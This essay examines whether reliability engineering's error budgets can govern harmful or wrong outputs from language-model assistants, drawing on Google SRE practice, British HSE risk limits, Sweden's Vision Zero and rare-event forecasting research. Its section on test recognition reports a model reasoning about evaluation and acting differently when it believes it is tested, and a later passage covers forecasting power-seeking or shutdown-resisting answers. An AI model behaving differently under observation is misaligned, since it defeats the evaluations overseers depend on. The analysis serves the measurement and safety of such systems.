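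Reliability engineers' own examples can be much more conventional and leave out what the model says. In slides from Bloomberg for the SREcon conference, Griffith (2025) proposes that 99.9% of requests to a language model should start producing a reply within half a second, measured over a rolling day. A second example requires more than 99.9% of requests to finish without a server error.

Research proposals do not test the idea either. Jouneaux and Cabot's AgentSLA format, for example, could make objectives easier to share between companies without making any model more accurate.

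### What practitioners say they can measure

Many teams may not yet be able to measure model behaviour well enough to set an error budget for it. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries by Splunk, which also sells monitoring software. Of the respondents, 85% considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, but 58% said they could reliably catch it.

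Even 58% is probably too high, because a team can't count the inventions it missed unless people reread answers that nobody flagged, as they did for the coffee-ordering agent. The survey also found that more than half of respondents couldn't measure whether the agents that diagnose their system failures are right.

About half said that their monitoring tools weren't designed for AI, a finding that would suit a company selling newer tools. Two other findings are less favourable to the industry. In 57% of organisations, monitoring costs more than the infrastructure it monitors, and half had received an unexpectedly large bill for monitoring data that year. These costs matter for behavioural objectives because the usual way to make an estimate less uncertain is to judge more answers, which adds to the cost.

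Another 38% said their organisation hadn't decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent: the data scientists who built the model, the engineers who run the servers, or the security team. In those organisations, nobody has clear authority to enforce an error budget.

### Whether budgets make models behave better

No published study appears to compare teams that use error budgets for model behaviour with teams that don't. Honeycomb has reported a before-and-after result for one feature, Query Assistant, and most of the other advice comes from companies that sell the tools they describe. In a later promotional post, Honeycomb suggested that monitoring live data with SLOs could be "the key to mitigating hallucinations", but it gave no hallucination rate. Query Assistant's indicator would have caught a hallucination only if the error stopped the query from running.

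Carter (2023), in *Observability for Large Language Models*, turned Honeycomb's experience into guidance for other developers. The advice is useful even without a controlled trial, because a team that records what users asked, what the model returned and what went wrong will almost certainly find faults to fix. The untested claim is that adding a target and an error budget helps further, either by making teams repair faults sooner or by stopping harmful releases.

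A large company with 20 AI products could test this by giving error budgets to ten chosen at random and, after six months, having outside reviewers label the same number of answers from each product. The reviewers should not rely on the teams' own indicators, because only the teams with budgets would have a reason to make theirs look good. They should also count refusals and releases, since a budget could affect both.

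The number of products would limit such a study more than the number of answers. If each product's error rate drifts up or down by about half a percentage point over six months for unrelated reasons, the difference between two groups of ten products would be uncertain by about plus or minus half a point. A fall from 2% to 1.5% in the group with budgets would be barely distinguishable from chance, however many answers the reviewers read.

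The developers of the most capable models could provide better evidence, since they have enough traffic to measure small changes. None appears to have published a behavioural objective with both a time window and a consequence for missing it. OpenAI has published failure rates and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, but it has apparently not said, for example, what rate of harassment over what period would require it to withdraw a model already in use.

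## Why harmful outputs cannot all be charged to one budget

An error budget adds failures together as if they were interchangeable. It also refills as old failures leave the window, which makes sense only if users recover from them. Both assumptions are roughly true of failed page loads, because the user can reload the page and will have forgotten the failure by next month. But if an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user takes it, a correct answer the next day doesn't undo the harm.

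Suppose the invented assistant has a budget of 100 harmful outputs per four-week window. In one window it produces 90, all of them insults. In the next it produces 80, 30 of which give workable instructions for making a poison. Because the budget counts all harmful outputs equally, the assistant has improved by this measure, and its operator may continue releasing.

Google accepts that a failed sign-up matters more than a failed background check for new e-mail, but it considers the overall success rate a reasonable approximation in many cases. The approximation is not reasonable when private data leaks, as with the exposed contacts. Google would shut down that service regardless of how much budget was left, because the leak could destroy users' trust. Google also notes that the definition of a safety-critical product typically includes its tolerance for risk. Google's own services had no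 such defined tolerance, so its engineers had to work one out with each product's owners.

### Severity tiers

The simplest repair is to sort failures into severity tiers and give each tier its own budget, so that a fall in insults can't pay for a rise in poison recipes. The operator might divide its 100 permitted harmful outputs like this:

| Tier | Example | Permitted per 1,000,000 answers | Response to one case |
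|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An insult | 90 | Count it |
| Serious | A message written to frighten a named person | 10 | Count it, and have a person read it the same day |
| Grave | Encouragement to someone who has mentioned suicide | No budget | Treat it as an incident |

The operator rarely learns what users did with an output, so it has to assign severity tiers by what could plausibly happen if someone acted on it. Rabanser and colleagues score each task by its most severe violation. In their tests of customer-service agents, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and high-severity violations were rare.

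A few grading mistakes can use up a small tier's budget. If reviewers wrongly placed one in ten of the 90 insults in the serious tier, those nine cases would nearly exhaust its budget of ten. Placing a serious output in a lower tier is more dangerous, so a disputed case should stay in the higher tier until someone settles it. Small tiers are also hard to measure. At the permitted rate, a serious output would appear in the assistant's ordinary sample only about once every seven weeks, so the operator would also have to judge the answers that its filter marks as risky.

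Tiers can also save money. Google describes a similar division of Bigtable, a storage system that some teams use to answer users immediately and others use for offline analysis. Making all of it extremely reliable would cost too much, so Google can run separate clusters for the two purposes, and those for offline analysis may cost only 10% to 50% as much as the others. An assistant's operator could likewise reserve its slowest and most expensive checks for topics where a mistake could be serious.

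### Weighted budgets

An operator that wants to keep a single budget can charge more for worse failures:

budget used = sum of (number of failures of each kind × weight of that kind)

Suppose the operator counts all errors against one budget of 10,000 points every four weeks. A trivial error, such as the wrong release year for a film, uses one point. A serious error, such as a dose that could kill, uses 1,000 points, so 1,000 trivial errors use as much of the budget as one serious error.

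Even with that weight, the budget permits ten potentially fatal doses if the assistant makes no trivial errors, or five if it makes 5,000. An engineer who halves the number of wrong film dates from 10,000 to 5,000 therefore makes room for a release that gives five people a dangerous dose. Over a year, that is 65 people. Most people would reject this trade, because giving other people accurate film dates does not compensate anyone who receives a fatal dose.

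The weight is also far too low by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, valued preventing one death at about £1 million. HSE uses the figure to decide which safety measures are worth their cost, and stresses that it isn't the worth of any real person's life. If one dangerous dose in a hundred led to a death, each dose would represent an expected loss of £10,000, and a weight of 1,000 would value the harm from a wrong film date at £10. If a wrong date instead costs someone 10p of their time, the weight should be 100,000.

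At that weight, a single grave error would use up the budget ten times over. Any weight larger than the budget in practice permits no such failures. The exact weight therefore matters most for moderately severe failures, where people may disagree about what it should be. HSE had this problem when it compared different kinds of deadly risk. It found no generally agreed weights for, say, the death of a child against that of an elderly person, or for death from a dreaded disease such as cancer.

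Sampling also makes the estimate unstable. Each grave error in the sample represents about 18 in the full traffic, or roughly 18,000 points, so a single answer could move the estimate from well within the budget to nearly twice it. Weights work better within a tier, for example to count a wrong price as three wrong film dates, because there neither a mistaken weight nor an unlucky sample can hide a death.

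### Events with no budget

Google's engineers have moved away from error budgets for their worst failures. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets suited web services that stored little data of their own, but that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur". These losses include privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations, and they describe the error budget for them as zero.

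Treating every grave output as an incident works better than applying a literal budget of zero to releases. Someone responds immediately, whatever the state of the other budgets, and restricts the feature until the team has found and repaired the fault. Under a literal budget of zero, one grave output would breach the objective for the whole four-week window, so releases would stay frozen even if engineers had fixed the cause within an hour.

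The list of such events has to be short, because if the operator treated all 100 harmful outputs as incidents, it would have three or four a day, and people would soon stop responding to them as emergencies. "No budget" describes how people respond to an event, not how often it happens. By the rule of three, finding no grave outputs among 56,000 judged answers is compatible with about 54 in the full 1,000,000. The only certain way for the assistant never to recommend a fatal dose is to decline every question about doses, which would harm people who needed the correct answer.

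A count of events that should never happen can't give early warning, so Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for what safety engineers call hazard states. A hazard state is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances turn bad. A system may stay in a hazard state for a long time before anything fails, which gives engineers time to act.

Their example is an outage at Google in 2021. A program that trimmed unused computing quotas received a false reading of how much a critical service was using, and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. An error budget would have looked healthy during those weeks, because no requests were failing yet.

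For the assistant, one hazard state would be answering questions about doses while the software that checks doses against a medical reference is switched off. The operator could measure the share of dose answers that went through the check. If 50 out of 10,000 went out unchecked, the indicator would be 99.5%. Unlike fatal errors, unchecked answers are common enough to count and to have an ordinary error budget. This indicator wouldn't include mistakes that the check misses. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also found that fixing the 2021 problem required redesigning other parts of the system, which a new objective for the quota program wouldn't have achieved.

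### Whether a permitted number licenses harm

Some people object to setting any permitted number of serious harms. If an operator's budget allows threatening messages to frighten ten people every four weeks, the tenth case is within the plan, and the operator can count it against the budget without having to explain it to the person affected.

This objection applies more strongly to an error budget than to an ordinary limit. Google tries not to exceed its objectives by much, partly because extra reliability wastes chances to add features. By the same logic, a team that had caused two of its ten permitted serious harms could justify a riskier release.

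Swedish road safety policy follows a principle much closer to the objectors' view. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a bill based on Vision Zero, the policy that eventually nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, explain that such losses can "never be ethically acceptable" and that society may not exchange life and health for other benefits. After any road death or serious injury, the system's designers must take steps to prevent a similar one, even if the road user broke the rules. The same principle would make an operator responsible for harm to users who misused its assistant.

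Vision Zero aims to prevent lasting harm, so minor injuries and damaged cars are mostly outside its scope. Tingvall and Haworth point out that a safe junction might have more accidents than a dangerous one, provided none causes lasting harm. They derive speed limits from what a human body can survive: about 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians, 50 where they may hit each other from the side and 70 where they may collide head-on. An operator could likewise limit what its assistant may do according to how bad a mistake would be. For example, it could let the assistant draft a bank transfer but require a person to send it.

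The case for stating a number is that every deployed system has some rate of grave failures. An operator that refuses to name a rate still chooses one through how much it tests and which questions it lets the assistant answer, but nobody outside can challenge that choice. Sir Frank Layfield made this argument about nuclear power in 1986, in his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on them.

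HSE's guideline limit for an individual's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. It considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable. For aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

But HSE does not let companies use up the allowance. When a risk is between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, they must keep reducing it until further measures would be unreasonable, and HSE deliberately favours safety when weighing the cost. Actual risks have been far below the limit. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. This is some evidence that companies do not necessarily let risks rise to a published limit, although these companies also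 had a legal duty to reduce risks, and HSE had set the limit for the activities that are hardest to control.

Sweden also sets numerical targets for road safety. Trafikverket's *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022* gives an interim target of at most 133 road deaths in 2030, half the average of 266 in 2017 to 2019. ITF, an international transport body, also reports a ceiling of 3,100 serious injuries. The government agency Transport Analysis (2025) counted 210 road deaths in 2024, down from 229, and judged the halving realistic. The target marks progress towards zero and does not permit anyone to build a more dangerous road after a year with few deaths.

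An operator could treat grave harms the same way. It would publish its best estimate of the rate, along with a ceiling that it lowers over time and never raises. It would make every improvement whose cost is reasonable, and never use a month with few or no such harms to justify a riskier release. This is better than refusing to state a number, because outsiders can check whether the rate is falling. It answers most of the objection about licensing, but someone still has to choose the ceiling. Under Google's procedure a product manager would choose it, whereas Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the decision.

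Even a target of zero requires trade-offs. Tingvall and Haworth accept that if a country won't invest in safer roads, its traffic must slow down. Critics of Vision Zero reply that money spent on preventing the last few road deaths could do more good elsewhere. An assistant's operator faces a similar choice when a stricter filter would prevent one dangerous answer but withhold thousands of useful ones.

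### Who receives the failures

The assistant's 100 permitted harmful outputs could reach 100 users once each or five users 20 times each, and both would use the same amount of the budget. A single insult is easy to shrug off, but if the five users have delusions and the assistant confirms them night after night, each reply may do more damage than the one before. Separate objectives for each language or topic would reveal differences between those groups, but not harm concentrated on five people within one of them.

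HSE recognises that a hazard with a low average risk may still fall unfairly on the young, the old or people who are particularly susceptible. It gives the example of domestic gas in Britain, where the annual risk of death averaged about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s, below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. But some landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action and publicised the need for the checks, even though the average risk was satisfactory.

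The total can also be unacceptable when each person's risk is low. Suppose the invented assistant has 100,000 users, and each faces HSE's maximum risk for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten would die every year because of its answers. No operator could defend those deaths by saying that each user's risk was within the limit. HSE did not write its limits for chatbots, and it treats public concern about the total as a separate test that often matters more. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, HSE also asked inspectors to check both the total risk and whether any group or individual bore an unusually high one. Inspectors could also expect a company to spend more on safety if hospitals, children or elderly people were nearby.

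Harmful outputs may hurt people who don't benefit from faster releases. A new model can give a programmer better code and the operator more customers while giving a teenager in crisis worse advice. The target of a threatening message may never have used the assistant. Users can choose to accept less reliability for themselves in return for a newer model, but they can't make that choice for other people. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society than for workers in the industry. An operator could likewise set a tighter budget for harm to people who don't use its product.

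### Limits for each user

HSE describes an "equity-based" approach to risk, which starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection and often leads to a limit on the risk to any individual. It contrasts this with a "utility-based" approach, which compares total costs and benefits and sets no upper limit on the risk to one person. An error budget resembles the utility-based approach because only the total counts. The operator could add an equity-based limit by requiring that no user receive more than two harmful outputs of any kind in four weeks, and treating every breach as an incident.

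The ordinary sample is almost useless for enforcing such a limit. The judge reads only 5.6% of answers, so for each of the five users who received 20 harmful outputs, the chance that it reads at least two of the 20 is only about 31%. To check every user, the judge would have to read all 1,000,000 answers, 18 times as many as it reads now.

The operator could instead choose users at random and judge everything the assistant told them. If each user receives ten answers on average, the same 56,000 labels would cover 5,600 people. If none of them exceeded the limit, the operator could be 95% confident that no more than about 54 of its 100,000 users did. That is a useful estimate of how harm is distributed, but it doesn't protect the 94% of users whose conversations nobody checked.

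False flags also build up for heavy users. If someone receives 2,000 answers in four weeks, a judge with a specificity of 0.999 will wrongly flag about two of them. About a third of such users would appear to exceed a limit of two without having received anything harmful, so a person has to confirm each flag before it counts.

Following up confirmed cases requires judging far fewer answers than checking everyone. Whenever a person confirms a harmful output, the operator can have the judge read that user's other recent answers. For each of the five users who received 20 harmful outputs, the ordinary sample has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them, so following up would probably identify most of these users. If the assistant were at the limit of its harm budget, there would be about six confirmed cases in four weeks. Even if each of those users had received 300 answers, following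 up would add only about 1,800 labels, or 3% more than usual. Judging every answer that the filter marks as risky would find more of these users, unless the filter kept missing the same person's conversations.

Limits for each user also reduce privacy, because the operator has to link conversations to a person and keep a record that may show, for example, that someone repeatedly discussed suicide. The link fails when people share an account, use temporary chats or open a new account. Someone who stops using the assistant after one bad experience will never reach a limit of two.

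Assessing every real person would take too many resources, so HSE assesses hypothetical people instead, such as the person most exposed to a hazard, or a healthy worker who handles a chemical for exactly 40 hours a week. It usually needs several to cover everyone at risk. Using hypothetical people also prevents employers from claiming that a hazard is harmless because they replace their workers before any of them has been exposed for long.

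Before a release, an assistant's operator could simulate hundreds of long conversations with each of three invented users: a teenager who talks about self-harm every night, a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, and a nurse who asks about lethal doses. It could set a limit on harmful replies for the first two and on refusals for the nurse. The simulations wouldn't expose anyone's private conversations, but they would protect only the kinds of people the operator had thought to include.

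## Where model failures differ from server failures

An error budget depends on assumptions about how failures happen and how much harm they do. The past failure rate must be a reasonable guide to the future rate, failures must be mostly independent, and the service must behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Web servers usually meet these conditions closely enough. Language models can violate all three, and some of their possible failures are too rare for ordinary testing to establish their rate.

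An opinion article from the consultancy Thoughtworks lists five assumptions behind conventional monitoring, the first of which is that the same input always produces the same outcome. Language models often violate this assumption, but error budgets don't depend on it. Engineers already treat failures as chance events because they can't know which request will meet a network fault or a hidden bug. An error budget can therefore handle a model that errs at random in 1% of its answers. Problems arise when that rate changes or when the errors occur together.

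### When the past is a poor guide

A program's failure rate depends on who uses it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They added that nobody could predict a program's reliability under one pattern of use by testing it under another. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same is true of language models, so a claim about reliability should name the users and conditions it covers.

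A new model can change those conditions by itself, because people ask a more capable model to do more. Suppose the invented assistant learns to read medical scans, and users send it 20,000 scans in the first four weeks. If it misreads 10% of them, it makes 2,000 errors, which use up a fifth of its budget for factual errors. Those requests didn't exist when the operator measured the old version. Williams and colleagues warn that their replay forecasts are not evidence about such sudden changes in what a model can do.

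Gradual changes are easier to manage. They were not the main cause of the worst replay forecasts for GPT-5.4, and an operator that measures continuously will see them within weeks.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for failures that ordinary users never meet. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. An engineer improving reliability can reasonably ignore such faults. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 of them prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. But an attacker who finds a 5,000-year fault can trigger it every minute and tell others how.

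An odd request could make the invented assistant produce forbidden instructions. If no ordinary user has typed it, the operator would measure a rate of zero however many answers it judged. If somebody then publishes the request on Saturday morning, and 2,000 people use it five times each by Sunday night, the assistant will have produced 10,000 harmful outputs in a weekend, which is as many as its objective permits in almost eight years.

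Conventional services also suffer attacks, and their engineers still find error budgets useful. After an attack on a model, the harmful-output indicator still gives a fair record of what users received, but last month's count can't predict the next attack. A better guide would be how many hours skilled testers need to find a new exploit and how quickly engineers can close one. If the weekend's attack produced its 10,000 harmful outputs at a steady pace over 36 hours, closing the exploit after three hours would have limited them to about 800, which is still eight times the four-week budget.

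### One set of weights

When one server in a hundred breaks, about 1% of requests fail. But a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy, so everyone who asks a question that triggers it may get the same wrong answer on the same day.

Two assistants could each average 100 harmful outputs per four-week window but fail in different patterns. The first makes unrelated errors, and most of its windows contain between 80 and 120 harmful outputs. The second usually produces none, but in about one window in ten, a news event prompts many people to ask a question that the model always answers dangerously, resulting in 1,000 harmful outputs. The second assistant has a 39% chance of producing no harmful outputs for nine windows in a row, so its operator could see none for eight months and have learned very little about the risk.

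Shared causes also make false alarms more common. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose the 20 factual errors in the assistant's daily sample come from four misconceptions, each of which spoils five answers. The operator has in effect counted only four events. The daily total could then range from 0 to 40 by chance, compared with 11 to 29 if the errors were independent. An alarm set at 35 errors would go off by chance about one day in nine, instead of once in two years.

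Server failures often have shared causes too, since a bad configuration can reach every machine within minutes. Error budgets handle this by counting failed requests regardless of cause, which works equally well for a model. A shared cause also makes repair efficient, because one correction reaches every user at once. The operator can keep the budget but should group errors by cause, calculate the budget's uncertainty from the number of causes, and put less trust in a clean record.

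Models that share no code can still fail on the same questions, so adding a second model may not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this happens with separately written programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Two models can fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose 1% of questions are hard, and two unrelated models each get half of the hard questions and 0.5% of the others wrong. Each model errs about 1% of the time. Even if only the difficulty of the questions connects their errors, both will be wrong on about one question in 400, compared with one in 10,000 if the errors were independent. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found the same pattern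 in ordinary software. Separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

### When the model can recognise a test

A web server handles an engineer's test request the same way as a customer's, but a language model may be able to infer from the request that it is being tested.

When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from live traffic, it recognised nearly all the traditional tests, mostly from obvious clues such as the format of an exam question.

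A model may be able to identify a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also used monitors to check the model's reasoning. In tests designed to reveal unwanted goals or cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in live traffic. It reasoned about how people would oversee or score its work in 62% to 76% of samples from these tests, compared with 0.12% of live conversations.

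A model might notice a test and still behave normally, but the monitors judged that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. This is evidence of changed behaviour, though it depends on one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning.

A small change in a model's behaviour during tests could badly distort a forecast of its live failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves a tenth as often when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests but mistakes 5% of live conversations for tests. Its failure rate in live use would be almost nine times its rate in testing. A developer that set a four-week error budget from the test results would use it up in a little over three days.

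This is an argument for error budgets, because an operator that judges live traffic measures the model mostly when it doesn't treat the conversation as a test. Replay shares much of this advantage, since all three measures of test recognition in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their live values. Test recognition is more of a problem for the operator's other tools, including the hourly fixed prompts and the thresholds a model must pass before release.

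Measurement also changes a model's behaviour more gradually, through training. If a developer trains each version to avoid whatever the judge flags, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones the judge misses. A second judge that is not used in training would reveal some of them.

### Failures too rare to test for

An operator would want evidence that the most serious failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one system failing at that rate, would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

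In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to confirm a very low failure rate. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a dependable estimate.

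Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a perfect result. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate:

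chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = hours tested without failure ÷ (hours tested without failure + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must first have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

The same formula works for answers instead of hours. If a perfect judge finds no grave outputs in the 56,000 answers it checks over four weeks, the chance that the next 56,000 answers contain none is one half. The assistant gives that many answers in under two days. The chance that the next 1,000,000 answers contain no grave outputs is about 5%.

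A more optimistic starting belief gives a better result, but most of the conclusion then comes from that belief. The obvious basis for optimism is a developer's record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* successes in *n* attempts, with no other knowledge. A developer whose last eight models caused no disaster could claim a 90% chance that the ninth won't either. This is probably generous, because the formula treats the new model as another trial of the same kind, and developers release new models because they can do new things.

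According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Chatbots have one advantage over aircraft: a developer with enough computers can test many conversations in parallel, and the evidence depends on the number of inputs tested, not the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day in service, and engineers can test ten a second, the wait for the first failure falls to about 1.3 years. By the rule of three, 3 billion test conversations without a failure would show that a model fails in fewer than one in a billion conversations.

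The judge's errors would then become the obstacle. With a specificity of 0.999, it would wrongly flag about 3 million of those conversations. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take people 250,000 hours. The conversations would also have to represent what users will ask. The invented assistant would need about 230 years to collect 3 billion real questions, and users' questions would change in that time.

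### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer that can measure how close a model comes to failing doesn't have to wait for a failure. A model may answer the same query safely many times and dangerously once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of dangerous answers the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, that probability is 0.1%, but a test that asked once would almost certainly record a refusal. The chance of at least one dangerous answer grows with the number of queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, it is 63%.

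The forecast uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a larger deployment. It relies on a pattern from extreme value statistics, in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability by a constant less than one. In this invented example, the constant is two thirds.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Logarithm (base 10) | Basis |
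|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −6 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | −2.67 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.78 | Forecast |

Extrapolation magnifies any error in the measurements. If the second logarithm were −4.5 instead of −4, the final forecast would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest values in the test, so a few unusual queries can change the result a lot.

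To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested several versions of Claude on 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast how dangerous the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical model had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

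Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of about 20. If a forecast of 2% were wrong by that much, the true risk could be 0.1% or 40%. Such a forecast may be good enough to decide that a risk deserves investigation, but an operator couldn't base an error budget on it.

The method worked better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points across questions. The average error was 14 points on the questions a developer would most want to forecast, where no test prompt had yet pushed that probability above 50%.

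Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, so they missed answers that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that checked complete answers for useful instructions, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users keep sending the same kinds of query and that attackers don't adapt, so their method would not have predicted the weekend attack on the invented assistant.

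Several papers from 2026 use forms of importance sampling to try to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and corrects for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, for a total of 0.05 in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimating probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. A developer who took 500 samples from the original model would most likely see no harmful answers.

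The correction fails if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, but the unsafe version gives it only once in 100,000. In 500 samples, that answer would almost certainly not appear, and the estimate would be half the true rate. If it did appear once, it would count as ten failures and make the estimate about 100 times too high. A developer would have no sign of the underestimate, because the method would return a plausible number.

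In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an unsafe version of it, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end harmfully. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead presents a method that learns which inputs cause errors and tests more of them. It reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time. That precision applies to benchmarks that models already answer almost perfectly, not to future questions from the public.

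The choice of inputs limits all of this work. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) can estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. But they generated the prompts artificially, and their estimates varied substantially depending on how they did so. They warn against treating the probabilities as rates in real use.

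*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes changing the model instead of the forecasting method. The method randomly splits training tasks into a small set and a large one, uses the small set to forecast the worst result in the large set, and trains the model to make that forecast accurate. Predictable failures would help an operator plan, but the forecast would still depend on future tasks resembling the training tasks.

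### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Even knowing every failure rate exactly wouldn't establish that a system was safe. Reliability means doing what the specification requires, whereas safety means not causing intolerable harm. An assistant that is offline half the time is unreliable but may hurt nobody. A system whose parts all work as specified can still cause intolerable harm if the specification left something out.

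Suppose a clinic's records store weight in pounds, so a 20 kg child's weight is correctly recorded as 44. An assistant instructed to expect kilograms receives the number without a unit and correctly calculates the dose for a 44 kg patient. A checking program passes the dose because it does not exceed the adult maximum. The child then receives 2.2 times the intended dose, even though the records, the assistant and the checker could each have met an objective of 100%.

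Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for such cases. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, and an accident as a failure to control how the parts interact. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) introduced the model to reliability engineers. It describes several of Leveson's case studies, including contaminated water supplies, military air traffic control and a radiation therapy machine.

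Google has adopted Leveson's methods alongside its service level objectives. In their USENIX article on the change, Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that engineers used to describe an outage as a chain of failures and try to break the chain, for example by adding spare machines. That approach works up to a point but can miss accidents in which no component fails. In the 2021 quota outage, the program that cut the quota worked as designed. Engineers had paid close attention to how it changed quotas, but much less to how it received data on what a service was using.

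Google uses two methods based on STAMP. It uses CAST to examine past accidents, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for future ones by working out how each control in a system could become unsafe. A control can become unsafe in only four ways, which the table illustrates with a filter meant to block dangerous doses in the assistant's answers.

| How a control can be unsafe | Example with the dose filter |
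|---|---|
| It does not act when it should | It lets a fatal dose through |
| It acts wrongly or inadequately | It blocks the correct dose, which a nurse needs |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It removes the answer after the user has read it |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It stops checking after the twentieth message |

Engineers then look for the causes of each case. A fatal dose could get through because the filter misjudges it, because the filter doesn't know the patient is a child, because its decision never reaches the program that displays answers, or because that program ignores the decision. Engineers can find all of these causes on paper before anyone is hurt, while an error budget records them only when they cause failures in live use.

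Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's analyses each took engineers only weeks, and together found hundreds of ways systems could go wrong before any of them caused an outage. They don't report how many would eventually have caused one, or what other methods would have found with the same effort. But Google has kept using the approach. One presenter of the *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) had spent five years applying it to dozens of the company's critical systems.

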